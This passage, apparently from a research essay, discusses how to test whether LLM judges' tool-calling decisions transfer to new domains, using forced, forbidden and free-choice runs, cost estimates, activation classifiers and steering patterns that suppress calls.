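To measure how well tool use transfers, testers should therefore subtract the forbidden-run score from the free-choice score in each domain. In another invented example, a judge with free choice scores 85% in its training domain and 75% in a new one, and the same judge without tools scores 75% and 68%. The tool adds 10 points in the training domain and 7 in the new one. At most 3 points of the judge's 10-point drop come from worse tool use, because the other 7 also appear without tools. Even those 3 points may only mean that the tool has less to offer in the new domain, which a forced run would help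 to show.

Another test of the calling policy, suggested by this study's design, is to give the judge the same questions with answers from a weak model and then from a strong one. The topic stays the same, but the errors probably become harder to spot. A judge that estimates its own chance of error should call tools more often on the strong model's answers wherever its accuracy with tools forbidden is lower, while one that decides from the question alone would call equally often on both.

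### Distortions, costs and shortcuts

Forcing a call can produce behaviour that the judge would never show on its own. If it has to run code when judging a reply to a request for comfort, it may write a pointless program and base its verdict on the output, so the forced run underestimates $p_1$. Testers can check for this by comparing the forced and free runs on the items where the judge chose to call a tool. If accuracy is lower in the forced run, forcing itself does harm. The forbidden run can be biased the other way, because a judge, like Bai and colleagues' solver, may have had little practice without its tool, which makes the tool look more valuable than it is.

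Instructions don't reliably force or forbid tool calls. In the When2Tool experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 639 calls on 450 three-step tasks after being told not to use any tools. Asking the same model to reason first about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy on single-step tasks from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described calls without making them. Removing the tool is a more reliable way to prevent calls. Testers can force a call by writing the start of it and letting the judge finish, but this skips the planning that a judge like TIR-Judge does before its first program.

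The runs are also expensive, since eight attempts at each of 1,000 items in three modes take 24,000 episodes, and search engines may charge for each query. Even with eight attempts, the standard error on any one item can be as high as 18 percentage points, so testers can detect only large effects of a check on a single item. For smaller effects, they have to compare groups of similar items, and someone has to choose the groups.

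Reading the model's internal activations could take less compute. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained a simple classifier to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Classifiers trained on only three of the five kinds of task in each category did about as well, but they were tested on all five kinds, so this was a weak test of transfer.

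A judge's confidence is a less promising way to tell a decision to check from a memorised call pattern. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on calling decisions, models increasingly made the wrong decision with low uncertainty.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studied models that signal a call with the first thing they write. Subtracting one fixed pattern from the models' activations suppressed calls across different prompts, including requests worded unlike those used to find the pattern. Testers could look for such a pattern in a judge's training domains and see whether it also controls calls in a new one, although a judge that writes out a thought first makes its decision later in the text. Finding a shared pattern wouldn't settle whether the judge has a general skill,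 because a crude habit and a careful estimate could both trigger calls through the same pattern. But researchers could then test whether the topic of the prompt or the judge's own chance of error activates it.
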